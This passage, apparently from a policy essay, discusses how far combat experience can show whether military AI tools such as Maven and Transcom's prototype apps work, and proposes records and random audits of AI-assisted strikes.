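Combat tests systems in conditions that no test range can match. In the Aegis trials, crews could guess the direction from which the drones would attack, but soldiers in combat do not know in advance what a Russian jamming unit will do. The users are also ordinary soldiers who are tired and in real danger. If a drone works for months in those conditions, its users have good evidence that it is useful.

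Correction can also be fast. When the Iran campaign began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data specialists beside its operations staff and asked them for a working prototype of each new tool within 24 hours. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One tool summarised a day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. Staff tried the tools, the specialists revised them, and some are still in use.

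Transport is a good field for learning this way because many mistakes soon become obvious. If a summary reports that an aircraft has landed when it hasn't, someone at the airfield will complain. Some errors are harder to notice, though. Another tool searched diplomatic cables for news that affected transport, such as restrictions on flying over a country. If it missed a cable, staff might not find out until a government turned an aircraft away.

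Targeting gives much poorer feedback. A missile can hit the building its crew aimed at, as apparently happened in Minab, and count as a success in any record of hits. Photographs taken afterwards show that a building is gone, but often not who was inside. The Minab mistake became known because the building was a school and more than 100 children died. If another missile destroyed an empty warehouse that the army had mistaken for a depot, perhaps nobody would investigate. The number of known mistakes is therefore a minimum, and nobody can say how much higher the true number is.

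Combat also lacks a comparison group. The 2026 campaign struck targets faster than the 2003 invasion did, but much besides Maven had changed since then. To learn what Maven contributed, someone would have to compare similar staffs working on similar targets with and without it. Commanders will rarely allow this in a war, with good reason if they believe the tool saves lives. But when an army doesn't have enough of a new tool for everyone, it can choose by lot which of several similar units get it first, and so compare them fairly without holding any back.

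In combat, officers seldom learn whether they were right to reject a recommendation, so rejected recommendations provide little evidence. Testers can check these decisions in a field test because they know what was really there.

A good result in one war can also mislead an army about the next, as Patriot's reputation from 1991 misled the US Army before 2003.

War also changes who is harmed by mistakes. A wrong label in a field test wastes a practice round, but in war it can kill people who never agreed to take part and have no way to report a fault to the developer. This objection is weaker for a Ukrainian crew trying a new drone against an invading army, because the crew bears much of the risk itself and waiting for a better-tested drone could also lead to deaths. It is stronger when an army chooses the date of its own first strike, because the army can use the time before then to test.

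Combat is a good way to find faults that users can see and to learn how an enemy adapts, but a poor way to estimate how often a targeting system is wrong. An army should first test such a system with planted errors, where mistakes do little harm and testers know the answers, and then use experience in war to find what the test missed.

### What a usable combat record would contain

An army could learn more from combat by keeping better records, and much of the information it needs already passes through its software. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation include the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence. The threshold matters because NATO members already apply different ones, so two allies could act differently on the same detection.

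These details describe what the system produced. Investigators would also need to know what people did with it and what happened afterwards:

| What to record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including those that officers rejected, with the time taken and the reason | Whether officers were reviewing recommendations or approving nearly all of them |
| The model version, threshold and evidence on the screen | Whether an update or a lower threshold caused more errors |
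| The date of the latest intelligence on the site, and who overrode any warning | Mistakes like the one in Minab |
| Every launch, including drones that disappeared, with the jamming conditions | The hit rate, without counting only the flights that someone filmed |
| A later check of a random sample of targets, using new information | How often the target was wrong |

The random check of strikes is the most important item and also the most expensive. It has to include strikes that nobody has complained about, since an army that investigates only scandals will miss other errors. Analysts could check these strikes against later images, intercepted messages or reports from people on the ground.

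The sample doesn't have to be large. If analysts checked 300 randomly chosen targets from the 13,000 in Iran and found no mistakes, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong, which could still mean almost 130 wrong targets. They should separately report the targets they couldn't classify, because counting those as correct would make the system look better than it was.

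Some of this record must stay secret, because an enemy who knew which vehicles Maven most often missed would try to make others look like them. But an army can give the full record to independent testers with security clearances and publish only the overall rates. It also has to share the lessons quickly with the officers choosing the next targets.

Someone outside the units that use the system should keep the record, or at least audit it. Congress has authorised an evaluation team for military AI that could do this. Kane and Chaudhry report that, as of August 2026, the Pentagon had missed the deadline for setting up the team.
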